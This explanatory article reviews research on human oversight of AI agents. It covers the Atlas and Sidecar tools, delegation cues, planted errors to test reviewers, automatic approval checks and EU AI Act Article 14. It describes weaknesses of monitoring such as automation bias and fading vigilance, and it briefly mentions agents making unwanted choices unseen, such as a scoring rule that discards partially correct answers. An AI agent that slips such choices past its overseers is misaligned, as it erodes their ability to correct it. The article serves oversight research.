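Long projects contain far more choices than anyone could review. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a researcher who returns the next morning to find that an agent has processed over 120 papers, run 46 experiments and adopted a scoring rule that discards partially correct answers. The Atlas program shows which directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, and why. In a test with 14 researchers, participants reported that the agent's decisions were clearer and their own workload substantially lower than with an ordinary chat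 workspace.

Atlas may have reduced effort because people without it had to search a long transcript for the agent's decisions. The Path Map increased effort, perhaps because people without one had only one result to read and so had less to think about.

### Keeping people involved while they wait

Users could also catch unwanted choices while the agent is working, if they are paying attention. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), from the University of Toronto and Google DeepMind, interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. Ten said they often watched the agent for mistakes, and one had caught it looking in the wrong folder. But most found the log of its reasoning hard to follow, and one said, "I basically trust it". Eleven switched to other work during waits, and seven turned to their phones or social media. They found it hard to choose something else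 to do because they couldn't tell whether a wait would last seconds or an hour.

The researchers built Sidecar, a chat panel that sits beside the agent. While the agent works, a second AI lists decisions that the user's request left open and suggests ideas to explore. For example, if the agent is building a website for organising a shared meal, Sidecar might point out the formula the agent chose for the number of dishes. Users can discuss these points in the panel, which can't change the agent's work, and then prepare an instruction for the agent's next turn.

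Sixteen people used agents to make short videos or small web tools, with and without Sidecar. Each wait typically lasted a little over a minute. With Sidecar, participants spent 13% of their waiting time in other browser tabs, compared with 35% without it. They also felt more involved in what the AI was doing (a median of 5 out of 7, compared with 3.5), but reported more mental demand (5 compared with 2.5).

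With Sidecar, six participants discovered unwanted decisions before the agent had finished. One realised what kind of game the agent was building and intervened, but when working without Sidecar had understood what it was doing only after seeing the result. Participants differed in which decisions they wanted to know about. A designer who didn't code had no use for details of an algorithm and would have preferred to know where the agent got the spacing and font. Another participant was still following up one suggestion when the next appeared, and felt caught in a loop of thinking ahead.

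Many participants paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code. This helps if Sidecar lists the right decisions, but a user who reads only the list won't notice what the second AI has left out. Pu and colleagues collected ratings, logs and interviews, so they can't say whether the finished work was better. Participants may also have stayed on task partly because they were sharing their screens with a researcher, and five mentioned the tool's novelty.

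### Reliability cues, first opinions and planted errors

Users could better decide when to check an agent's work if they knew how reliable it was at the task. Gu (2026), in *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, proposes estimating this from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two AI models' answers. Software would sort each request into one of 30 types and show how often each model wins on that type. If ties are common, which Gu treats as a sign of risk, the software could ask the user a question or have a second model check the work.

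Gu found that knowing the type of request helped predict which answer people would prefer and how difficult the request was. No users tried the cues, so it's unclear whether they would help people delegate more sensibly. A high win rate could even mislead users, because a model might beat its rivals on visa applications and still get most of them wrong, and people may prefer a wrong answer because it is well written. Gu acknowledges that high scores could encourage over-reliance and proposes also showing the model's limitations. A more useful cue would be how often the agent completes real tasks of that type correctly. Zhou and colleagues recommend using such data in their model, because agents can look more capable on benchmarks than they are in practice.

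Asking for the user's opinion before showing the agent's seems to offer little protection by itself. It didn't help the physicians who classified heartbeats in Schlicker and colleagues' trial. Everyone in the Path Map experiment gave an estimate first, and those who then saw a single extreme result still moved towards it. Recording an analyst's first opinion could at least show the analyst, or their manager, where the agent had changed the analyst's mind.

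Planted errors could keep reviewers alert and measure how much they catch. Anthropic's test with a dangerous command measured how many testers caught it, but can't show whether regular tests would keep people alert, because each tester saw only one such command. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment gives a reason for doubt, because programmers' extra care after a visible failure seemed to wear off after a single correct task. If that pattern is real, an employer would have to plant errors often.

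Suppose a travel office reviews 1,000 bookings, five of them wrong, and plants another 20 errors. If planting them raises the catch rate from 20% to 60%, reviewers catch three of the real errors instead of one. At three minutes for each planted error, the office spends an hour to catch two more real ones, which is worthwhile if each would have taken more than half an hour to fix later. The office also has to remove any planted errors that reviewers missed before the bookings reach customers.

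The same 20 errors would give the office a rough estimate of its catch rate. If reviewers found eight, the estimate would be 40% (95% confidence interval 19% to 64%). This is imprecise but better than relying on how confident the reviewers feel, provided that the planted errors resemble real ones. A reviewer who becomes good at spotting misspelt names may still overlook an unsuitable fare.

Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer that failed more often. This warning applies less if the office tells reviewers that it plants some of the errors.

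### Leaving routine approvals to software

Another option is to have software judge routine actions and ask people only about plans and irreversible steps. The main evidence is Anthropic's test, in which the automatic check stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did. People also seem to use their judgement more on plans, which Claude Code's users reject much more often than single actions.

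Asking for approval only before irreversible actions would give people more time for each decision. Participants in Yan's simulated day of errands spent about 8 seconds on each prompt. At that rate, 200 prompts would take about 27 minutes. If only five of the 200 actions were irreversible, a person could spend more than five minutes on each in the same total time.

The division works only if the software can identify which actions matter. Sending an email may be routine if it confirms a meeting but serious if it accepts a job offer. A plan can also look harmless because it leaves out an assumption that will cause trouble, such as where the children on a school trip live. Zhou and colleagues suggest that agents present a structured plan before starting, and that their model could identify the parts that most need review. This might help with steps where the agent is likely to fail, but a step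 can also need review because the user cares about it.

One objection is that people would get less practice at supervising, and so become worse at judging the few difficult cases that reached them. Mitchell and colleagues' concern that skills fade when people stop doing the work makes this plausible. A second objection is that users would have to trust one company for both the agent and the check on it. If both run on similar models, they may misunderstand a request in the same way. The company could also loosen the check to make its agent look faster, and users might not notice.

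The reply to the first objection is that clicking "approve" is a poor way to practise judgement. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions, so there is little sign that repetition was teaching them anything. People would probably learn more by doing some of the work themselves, or by reviewing a few complete tasks and finding out what they missed.

The second objection is harder to answer. Users already trust the provider to build the agent, but an automatic check requires them to trust it further, with decisions they used to have a say in. They could reduce this dependence by using another company's check or having outsiders test the provider's. Fixed permissions, such as read-only access to an inbox, protect more firmly against the most serious actions because they apply even if every AI model involved misinterprets the user's instructions.

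### What EU law requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. Providers must enable the people responsible for oversight to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop the system safely. Providers must also enable these people to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

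Article 14 doesn't apply yet. In June 2026, the EU gave final approval to a delay, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives December 2, 2027 as the starting date for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. The Commission says the first group includes certain uses in education, employment and border control, and the second includes AI in lifts and toys. An agent that sorts job applications would therefore probably have to comply from December 2027, while an agent that books holidays would probably never have to.

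*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and so doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A provider can warn a bank's staff about over-reliance, but the bank decides how many loan applications they must review each hour. The paper also discusses how hard the Act's awareness requirement will be to enforce.

Awareness of automation bias may not achieve much. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions can't prevent the bias, and in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop study, a warning and labels made no clear difference to what people bought. The broader requirement that people can oversee a system effectively is more promising, because regulators could ask for evidence that it is met. For example, a company could plant errors and report how many its reviewers caught under normal time pressure.

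Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera to a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, border control and asylum. If each person catches 40% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 64%. But if both tend to accept the system's matches, the second person adds much less.
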